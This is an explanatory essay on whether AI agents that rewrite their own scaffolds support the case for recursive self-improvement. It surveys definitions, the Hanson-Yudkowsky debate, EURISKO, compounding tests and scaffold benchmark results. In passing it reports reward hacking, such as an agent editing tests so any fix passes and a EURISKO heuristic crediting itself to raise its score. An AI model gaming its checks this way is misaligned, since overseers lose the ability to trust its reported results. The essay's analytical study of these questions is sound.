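# Do AI systems that redesign their own scaffolds support the case for recursive self-improvement?

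## What are scaffolds, and what is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself in ways that make it better at producing further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of the idea in the 1960s. It has become a practical question because some AI systems now edit their own scaffolds. A scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent able to carry out tasks. Some of these systems score much higher after editing their scaffolds, and some people take this as early evidence that AI could speed up its own development.

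An agent with a better scaffold is not necessarily better at improving scaffolds, and a gain on programming tests does not necessarily carry over to AI research as a whole. How strongly such results support the case for recursive self-improvement depends largely on which part of the system changed and how the researchers measured the change.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. The numbers inside the function, called weights, determine how the model responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples. This is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Experiments on scaffold redesign usually don't change the weights.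 A model whose weights stay the same while its scaffold changes is called a frozen model.

On its own, a model can only return text. It cannot open a file, run a program or look up what it did yesterday. The scaffold supplies those abilities. Suppose a programmer wants a model to fix a bug. The control code sends the model a prompt that describes the bug and lists the available tools. The model returns a line of text requesting a file. The control code opens the file and puts its contents into the next prompt. This loop repeats until the model submits a fix or the control code reaches a limit and stops. A model in such a loop, choosing actions and responding to their results in pursuit of a goal, is an agent.

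The workflow is the part of the scaffold that sets the order of the steps. One workflow might submit the model's first attempt at a fix. Another might run the project's tests after each attempt, pass any error messages back to the model and allow three tries.

Researchers divide agents in slightly different ways. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that change both scaffold and weights, lists the model, the fixed text that opens every prompt, the code that routes tool requests, the code that extracts a final answer, and the grader that scores it. In their July survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent at time *t* as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They split the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness".

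Changing a model's weights requires training, which is slow and alters its behaviour everywhere. A scaffold is ordinary code and text, so a person or a program can edit it in minutes, review the change and undo it. This makes the scaffold the easiest part of an AI system for another AI system to modify.

### Benchmarks and budgets

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a collection of real software bugs with tests that a correct fix must pass. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports experiments on agents that choose training data for other models. The same model produced only plans under a weak scaffold and valid data policies under a strong one. The paper recommends that researchers describe scaffolds as carefully as models.

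A small example shows how a scaffold can raise a score while the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A scaffold puts the question to the model five times and returns the majority answer. If the five answers are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.259
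- all five right: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

The total is about 0.68. The score has gone up by eight points, at five times the cost, and not one weight has changed.

Now suppose a more elaborate scaffold also makes five calls per question and scores 66%. It beats a single call by six points but scores about two points lower than plain voting on the same five calls. A fair comparison therefore gives both scaffolds the same budget, whether measured in model calls, computing time or money. The search that produced the new scaffold also uses resources, and can use far more than running the scaffold once.

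A scaffold's design can affect performance even when the computing budget is fixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods under equal computing budgets: majority voting, repeated self-revision, debate between several copies of a model, and "mixture-of-agents", in which later calls combine the answers from earlier ones. Mixture-of-agents consistently performed best. The paper also found cases in which a larger model with no extra calls used computation more efficiently than a smaller model with many.

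The voting example depends heavily on the answers being independent. If a model is always right on 60 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 40, asking each question five times and taking the majority answer still gives 60% accuracy. Ren and colleagues raise this problem for methods that treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of correctness, because a confidently wrong model can reach the same wrong conclusion repeatedly. Voting can even lower accuracy. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, a five-way vote is right about 32% of the time.

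Choosing among scaffolds adds another source of error, because the winner may owe part of its score to luck. The selection benchmark is the set of tasks used to score scaffold changes and decide which to keep. If fifty scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 60% and each is scored on 100 questions, the best of them will typically score about 71% by luck alone. Researchers can catch this by running the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice. Reward hacking is a separate fault, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score's designers wanted to measure. For example, an agent might edit a project's tests so that any bug fix passes.

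### Four things called self-improvement

In the simplest case, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, reports that this works best when the criticism draws on something outside the model, such as a test result. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. Ren and colleagues do not count answer revision as self-improvement, because their definition requires a lasting change to the weights or the scaffold, and a system that only revises its answer starts the next task unchanged.

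Improving a scaffold from outside does produce a lasting change. This arrangement has two parts: a task agent, whose performance the researchers measure, and an improver, the agent or procedure that proposes changes to the task agent's scaffold. Some papers call the improver a meta-agent. The task agent works through tasks in an inner loop. The improver runs an outer loop: it reads the scores and error logs, rewrites the task agent's scaffold and tests the new version. In a slightly simplified form of Ren and colleagues' notation,

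Σₜ₊₁ = I(Σₜ; Sₜ)

where S is the evidence from running the task agent and I is the improver. The scaffold Σ changes from round to round, and I stays the same. However good the task agent becomes, the outer loop gets none of the benefit.

A system can also rewrite the scaffold that does the rewriting. This is natural for coding agents, since an agent that can edit software can edit its own. The formula becomes

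Σₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(Σₜ; Sₜ)

with the improver Iₜ now a part of the scaffold Σₜ. A better file-editing tool, for example, would help such an agent fix bugs and would also help it carry out its next change to itself. In practice a fixed check, such as a test suite, usually stands between the proposed change and the running agent, and the system discards changes that fail.

Finally, people use "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that produce better models, with new weights. In the modest versions, a model generates training data for itself or its successor. In the ambitious version, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

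### Which of these are recursive?

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey posted in August, defines recursive self-improvement strictly, requiring that the system be able to modify the mechanism that governs its future improvements. The survey turns this definition into a five-level scale.

- Level 1: people make every change.
- Level 2: the system suggests changes, and people check and apply them.
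- Level 3: the system proposes, tests and applies changes without help, but its improvement mechanism stays fixed.
- Level 4: the system also rewrites its improvement mechanism, and makes sustained progress within a limited domain.
- Level 5: the ability to improve carries over to broad and changing domains.

Only levels 4 and 5 are recursive self-improvement. Answer revision falls below the scale's threshold for self-improvement because nothing persists. A scaffold with an outside improver reaches level 3 at most, even if the gains are large and no person takes part. An agent that rewrites its own improver is a candidate for level 4.

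Using AI to build models is only sometimes recursive self-improvement. If a model generates its own training data and a fixed procedure does the training, the improvement mechanism has not changed. The same is true if a company uses AI to help train a better model and its staff then run the next round as before. The process becomes recursive when the new model takes over development work from the old one and does it better.

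Chen and colleagues instead distinguish systems mainly by their evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one version is better than another. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system changes its own criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside evaluator. A coding agent that rewrites its own improver but is scored on a fixed benchmark fits neither description neatly. By Chen and colleagues' count, nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind. Their sample contains only public papers, so it may miss the most advanced work inside AI companies.

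*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for any repeated process by which a system improves its own future performance. It reserves a narrower term, "recursive self-design", for cases that meet four conditions: people can inspect and modify the target system, an AI-driven process proposes the changes, test results influence which versions survive, and surviving versions can serve as starting points for later rounds. An outside improver that always builds on its last good scaffold could arguably meet all four, so this test is weaker than the August survey's. The paper also usefully distinguishes between kinds of edit. A new editing tool or a new way of ranking candidate fixes can qualify even if the model is frozen, because it changes how the agent works. Adjusting a retry count is only weak evidence of recursive self-design, and going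 from five votes to seven would be a similar change.

An agent may also be allowed to edit its own improvement process without managing to make it better. It might rewrite its whole scaffold for eighty rounds and get steadily better at fixing bugs, yet be no better at redesigning agents than when it started. Its structure would be recursive, but it would lack the growing ability to improve agents that makes recursion interesting.

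Gains compound when earlier ones raise the size or speed of later ones. Suppose an improver adds 10 points to a score in its first round. If it adds 10 more in each later round, the gains accumulate but don't compound. If it adds 12 in the next round and 14.4 in the one after, they compound. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 20. The argument for a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by better software alone on a fixed stock of computing hardware, depends on gains that compound. Compounding is hard to detect in benchmark scores, because scores stop at 100% and the easy fixes tend to come first, so gains can shrink from round to round even while the improver is getting better.

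Scores can also rise for ordinary reasons. Chen and colleagues judge that a large share of the gains in scaffold and agent self-improvement currently comes from "better engineering rather than from anything recursive". They base this partly on a comparison by Wunderlich and colleagues, in which the best method scored 7.1 points higher than a model that simply wrote out its reasoning, but used roughly 20 times as much computation. This support is indirect, because the comparison shows how much conventional methods and extra computation can add but did not test self-rewriting agents. Chen and colleagues also cite controlled studies of AI systems that search for new algorithms, in which success depended heavily on factors such as how the scaffold divided its budget between many shallow attempts and a few deep ones, independently of the model's capability. An experiment on a self-rewriting agent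 therefore needs a fixed improver as a control, with the same starting scaffold and budget. If both reach the same score, rewriting the improver added nothing measurable.

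## Why might better scaffolds speed up AI development?

The argument behind recursive self-improvement dates to 1965 and did not originally involve scaffolds. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could then design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and adds that many people have since questioned Good's conclusion, which Good considered certain.

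Even if machines can design better machines, each improvement might be much smaller than the last, until progress stops. The argument for recursive self-improvement therefore needs what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis": within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Someone who accepts that machines will design better machines can still doubt this thesis.

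### Improving the process of improvement

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts, which they republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, very fast rise in an AI system's abilities.

Yudkowsky's case starts from a distinction between improving an object and improving the process that does the improving. If an AI system writes a good chess program, the system itself stays the same. But if it writes a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories, it can install that version and start its next problem with a better memory.

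Yudkowsky compared this to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the $10 of interest each year has received $30 after three years, while one who reinvests it in more bonds also earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially. In symbols, y = f(t), where progress depends only on elapsed time, becomes dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. He used this equation to explain why he expected the future to break with past trends, but he did not think anyone could solve such an equation to predict a real AI system.

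Feedback of this kind can still fade. An optimising compiler translates programs, including itself, into faster machine code. In Yudkowsky's example, the compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the time it saves to find more speed-ups. Each later gain is 20% of the one before it, so the next two are 4 and 0.8 percentage points, and the total never passes 25%.

He expected most self-improving systems either to stall, as the compiler does, or to improve faster and faster, because steady progress would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. His main evidence that returns need not diminish fast was evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure, each new step towards the human brain did not take ten times as long as the last. However, the evolution of brains is weak evidence of how soon a program would run out of good edits to its tools.

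### Hanson's reply

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

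Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He thought a few key ideas were rarely enough to make a tool useful. It also needed "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared minds to cities, which he said work well because a great many details are right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one that is suddenly far better than New York.

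Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that a computer might make its user 10% better at some of the work of improving computers, but people still had to do the rest. Hanson doubted that modern computer tools made people only 10% more productive at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only the part of a gain that goes into further improvement matters, and he thought that part was small.

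Self-edited scaffolds fall somewhere between the two men's examples. If the model itself doesn't change, a new scaffold is more like Engelbart's tools than a redesigned brain, because it gives the same intelligence better tools and procedures. Unlike a computer mouse, however, a model in a scaffold can write the next scaffold.

### EURISKO

Both men also drew lessons from EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat conceived it in 1976 to fix a fault in his earlier program, AM, which explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers, but *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics he had written for sets did not suit the new subjects AM had reached, so the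 next program would have to find new heuristics as it went.

EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as everything else it worked on, so it could apply one heuristic to another. At first this almost always produced useless rules. Lenat (1983) explains that he solved the problem by splitting each heuristic into many short fields, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then often produced something meaningful. In one run, the program tried to broaden a heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version proved useless, so EURISKO deleted it and corrected its own method of improvement by writing several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that kind of change again.

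EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO started from a conventional fleet of about twenty large ships. It simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. That fleet won the US national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet, partly because some of its general heuristics still worked.

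Lenat had helped the program a good deal. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. He wrote that letting the program change its own control code had "always resulted in bugs". In an early case of reward hacking, one heuristic earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat eventually protected a small core of code from changes by the program.

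Lenat's 1983 paper mostly describes successes. Yudkowsky later wrote that EURISKO "ran out of steam" because each change it made to itself led to too few further changes. Lenat came to accept that such programs stop. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he argued that learning programs stop before becoming generally intelligent because they know too little. New learning happens at the edge of existing knowledge, he argued, and EURISKO knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) had already argued that AI's bottleneck was knowledge and that no sophisticated new control structure was necessary. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to enter millions of everyday facts by hand, and predicted that by about 1994 it would learn mostly by itself.

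Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. If a program's architecture matters less than what it knows, we should not expect a program that redesigns its own architecture to take off. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. It made its edits blindly or by simple rules, so he was not surprised that it stalled, and he saw no reason for a much more capable system to stall too. He considered Cyc hopeless. In 2008, fourteen years after Lenat's target date, even Hanson judged that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense.

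The stall fits both accounts, so it does little to decide between them. The evidence is also thin. Lenat's paper includes no comparison run with fixed heuristics, so we can't tell how much the self-editing contributed. A LessWrong post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), said that nobody seemed to have confirmed the results. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of consistent failure to build a system that improves itself indefinitely, and notes that the hope of doing so was nicknamed the "bootstrap fallacy".

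Today's language models have much of what Lenat and Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked. They start with broad general knowledge, and can read an error log and propose a fix. Both explanations of why EURISKO stalled therefore give some reason to expect a modern system to get further before it stalls, but we can't estimate how much further from either one.

### The argument for scaffolds

The modern argument needs five premises:

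1. **Scaffolds matter to capability.** The same model can do much more in a good scaffold than in a poor one.
2. **AI can improve scaffolds.** An AI system can find better designs with little or no human help.
3. **A better scaffold makes a better improver.** Edits that help an agent with its tasks also help it find and carry out later edits.
4. **The gains reach AI research.** They extend past programming benchmarks to the work of producing better AI systems, including the choice of what to try.
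5. **No ceiling stops the process early.** The limits of a frozen model, for example, do not end the gains while they are still small.

If AI can improve scaffolds but better scaffolds don't make it better at improving them, the result is useful automated engineering without recursion. The gains could still speed up AI research by, say, 30%, but that would be a one-time increase. EURISKO suggests that a program can get better at making improvements for a while and then plateau, and Hanson's argument about thousands of small insights is a reason to expect the same of other systems.

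Scaffolds are attractive mainly because an agent can change and test one within hours, without a training run. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the developer Phil Schmid calls the scaffold "the easier target". His example uses Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The makers of the coding agent Cline had improved their scaffold by hand, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 57%. A few months later, an agent applied the same method to a scaffold for another model, Kimi K3. The agent worked for 17 hours, used about $50 of computing, and raised the number of tasks solved from 69 to 79 out of 89. The new scaffold was better at retrying failed steps and detecting when the model was stuck in a loop. Schmid gives no score on held-out tasks, so the gain may be partly due to luck or to overfitting to that benchmark.

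Short trials also weaken Hanson's objection, because an agent can collect small insights by trying many changes. Schmid describes autoresearch, a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model improves. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that also helped in longer training. Together, these changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

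One benchmark run can show that a new scaffold helps an agent solve more tasks, but testing whether it also makes the agent better at designing scaffolds takes longer, because it requires further rounds of redesign. Lenat had a similar problem with EURISKO. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to use the heuristic to produce a dozen concepts and then test those.

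### A test for compounding

The simplest test compares each round's gain with the previous round's. Suppose the first round gains 10 units and each later round gains r times as much as the round before. If r is below 1, the total gain approaches a limit of 10 / (1 − r), which is 50 when r = 0.8. If r is 1, progress is steady, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates.

| Value of r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
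|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

After two rounds, the totals for the three cases are 18, 20 and 22, and ordinary noise in a benchmark score could hide the difference. An experiment has to run for many rounds to tell them apart. Real systems also will not have a constant r. The compiler's r was 0.2, but another system's r might start at 1.2 and fall to 0.5 once the system has made the easy changes.

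Yudkowsky borrowed this test from nuclear physics, where the corresponding number, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He called the outcomes an intelligence "fizzle" for k below 1, "combustion" for k slightly above 1 and "explosion" for k well above 1. He took combustion, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, to be Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed this. The case for a fizzle is based on searches in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. For example, using logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units of effort return 3. Adding those 3 units to the effort raises the return only to 3.0013, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

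The length of each round also matters. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons arrived late, which slowed the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, scaffolds can improve quickly even if r is only just above 1, as long as each round takes only hours. But if r is 1.2 and each round takes twice as long as the last, the gain per month falls.

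The test only works on a measure with no maximum. After the Kimi K3 agent went from 69 tasks to 79, only 10 tasks remained. The next gain could not have exceeded 10, so r could not have exceeded 1, however good the improver had become. Research output per dollar has no such limit, and dividing by dollars spent keeps a bigger budget from being mistaken for a better system. But it is hard to measure, because one result can be worth a thousand others. A narrower substitute, also with no maximum, is how fast a model can be trained to a fixed standard, as in the autoresearch experiment. On any such measure, a steady 10% improvement per round counts as compounding, because each round adds 10% of a larger amount.

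### Current views

Schmid is optimistic about what he calls "local recursion", in which agents write extensions that later sessions use by default. He argues that a frozen model can improve this way if it has an editable scaffold and an honest test. But he writes that "the recursive part is still missing", for two reasons. He saw no evidence in the Kimi K3 case that the agent had become better at finding its next change, and people still set the goals and control the tests. An agent that could edit its own test would soon learn to appear better without improving. For Schmid, true recursion requires the system to make its tests harder without gaining the ability to cheat on them. Improvement could compound without this, since a system could improve itself faster each round while outsiders measured its research output. But any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to measure further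 gains.

Other prominent forecasts concern self-improving AI in general. Schlak (2026) interviewed Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He said that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. Clune has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems.

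Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, was more doubtful. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve, and that the systems are not good enough at judging their own results. If a system cannot tell whether its latest change helped, the loop may stop after one round. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who long ago proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving the change was an improvement, expects AI to overcome these barriers. But he thinks the real leap will come when robots can build more robots, which scaffold editing alone would not achieve.

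## How much of an AI system's ability comes from its scaffold?

The modern argument's first premise is that scaffolds matter to capability. A model can do little without one, but it is harder to say how much a better scaffold adds over a decent one. On standard bug-fixing benchmarks in 2026, it usually adds a few percentage points or less. On longer tasks, a model can score nearly twice as high in one scaffold as in another, but the best scaffold for one model may be the worst for another.

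### Measuring scaffolds in training compute

In 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors made an early attempt to measure how much scaffolds contribute. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including scaffolds, prompting methods and tools. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so the paper converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the technique.

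Suppose that doubling the training compute raises a model's score by 4 points, and a new scaffold raises it by 12. The scaffold then raises the score as much as three doublings would, so its compute-equivalent gain is 2³ = 8. Davidson and his co-authors estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20.

The survey used published results rather than new experiments, and it covered some extra training as well as scaffolds. Each estimate applies to only one kind of task. A scaffold that helps as much as an 8-fold increase in training compute on bug fixing might not help at all with translation. The measure counts only training compute, so a scaffold can score highly by calling the model many more times per task.

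Since 2023, developers have trained models to reason at length and to use tools, which earlier models did mainly because a scaffold prompted them to. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so the compute-equivalent gain is hard to calculate for current systems. Instead, most studies now run the same model in several scaffolds and compare the scores.

### Bug-fixing benchmarks

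These comparisons need a control, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time it runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and, as a control, reran many of the same combinations with nothing changed. The smallest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, the command line. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, add long instructions, special tools for searching and editing files, and automatic shortening of the agent's history.

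The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. On the 45 hardest, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning one scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, solved 36 or 37 of these 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

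There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

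Scaffolds often changed the cost more than the score. All three scaffolds had the same limit on steps, but they could use different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and Liu and Han detected no benefit from the extra spending.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, using 642 tasks from a repaired version of a newer benchmark. They gave each agent 50 minutes per task and ran three models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another small scaffold. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all the runs, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. Those figures probably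 understate what a scaffold can do, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold and had little room to improve.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a measure with no such ceiling, called the "time horizon". An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Critics had suggested that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held the models back, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with the companies' own products. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and act again. The other, Triframe, generates several possible actions at each step and uses further model calls to rate them.

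The researcher recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. The test somewhat disadvantaged the commercial scaffolds, because their makers designed them to work with a human user. For example, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present.

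*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports larger effects. Changing the scaffold alone changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Repeat runs usually vary less than this. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on the same benchmark differed by at most 6 points. But Epoch AI's figures are for the largest gaps, which may come from one unusually poor scaffold. METR compared scaffolds that already worked well, so the two results are compatible.

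### Longer tasks

Most SWE-bench tasks require changes to only a few files. Terminal-Bench 4 has harder command-line tasks and allows up to eight hours for each. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 63 of these tasks in four scaffolds, and also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own products. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Maker's own scaffold |
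|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

Claude did best in OpenHands and worst in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra did the reverse. A company that tested both models only in OpenHands would choose Claude, even though GPT-6 Astra led by 30 points in Pi.

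Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs. If 13% of outcomes changed between identical runs, as on the hardest SWE-bench tasks, about 8 of the 63 outcomes would change, and many of those changes would cancel out. Claude's 17-task gap between OpenHands and Pi is therefore hard to attribute to chance, unless Terminal-Bench results vary much more than that. GPT's 7-task gap could be mostly noise.

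Spending also differed, but it did not explain the higher scores. GPT cost $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness and $4.66 in Pi, yet it scored 8 points lower in DeepSeek Harness than in Pi.

Many of the differences came from simple settings. Pi sets no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs on Terminal-Bench and an easier benchmark, an agent in Pi started a command that never finished and waited until the run's time ran out. In one matched pair of runs, Kimi K3 made the same mistake with an image editor in both Pi and openJiuwen. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and the model then identified its mistake, checked the image and completed the task in 11 minutes. In Pi, the model received no further output and failed. Errors in the connection to the model's provider, which had even less to do with scaffold design, also cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in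 Pi and explain some of its low score there.

An improver that reads error logs could plausibly find a missing time limit, but fixing it helps only once.

An older Terminal-Bench comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), found smaller effects. It ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Scaffolds can therefore have large effects on long tasks, but do not always have them.

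Results on ProgramBench are better evidence that elaborate scaffolds can help strong models. In this benchmark, an agent can run a finished program and must write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong models on all 200 tasks, with a limit of 300 steps. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1, 52.5 and 52.8 in the same scaffolds.

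Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out where such gains come from. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added about 4 points. Specialised helper agents, which studied the original program, compared the copy with it and reviewed the result, added 4 to 6. General-purpose helpers lowered the scores. Compressing the agent's history lowered them by 4 to 5 points, apparently because the agent lost details it later needed. In one task, the agent in unmodified mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 3 times before writing its copy, which passed 62% of the tests. With all the components added, the agent ran the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

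A better scaffold can make up for a weaker model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the scaffolds from the start and end of an automated redesign. Each run on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, had a budget of $20. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored 1,858 in the later scaffold, while Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 in the earlier one. The gap is just under two standard errors, so it is probably real. A budget in dollars also favours the cheap model, which can make more attempts for the same money. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the later scaffold helped less, and Fable 5's scores in the two scaffolds were within one standard error.

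### Do newer models absorb their scaffolds?

A scaffold may require the model to test its work before submitting it. If the next model does this without being required to, it has absorbed that part of the scaffold. Some results fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra did well in Pi partly because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands, so it rarely needed the scaffold to set them. Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks changed by at most one task when Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, or replaced the whole scaffold with a year-old version.

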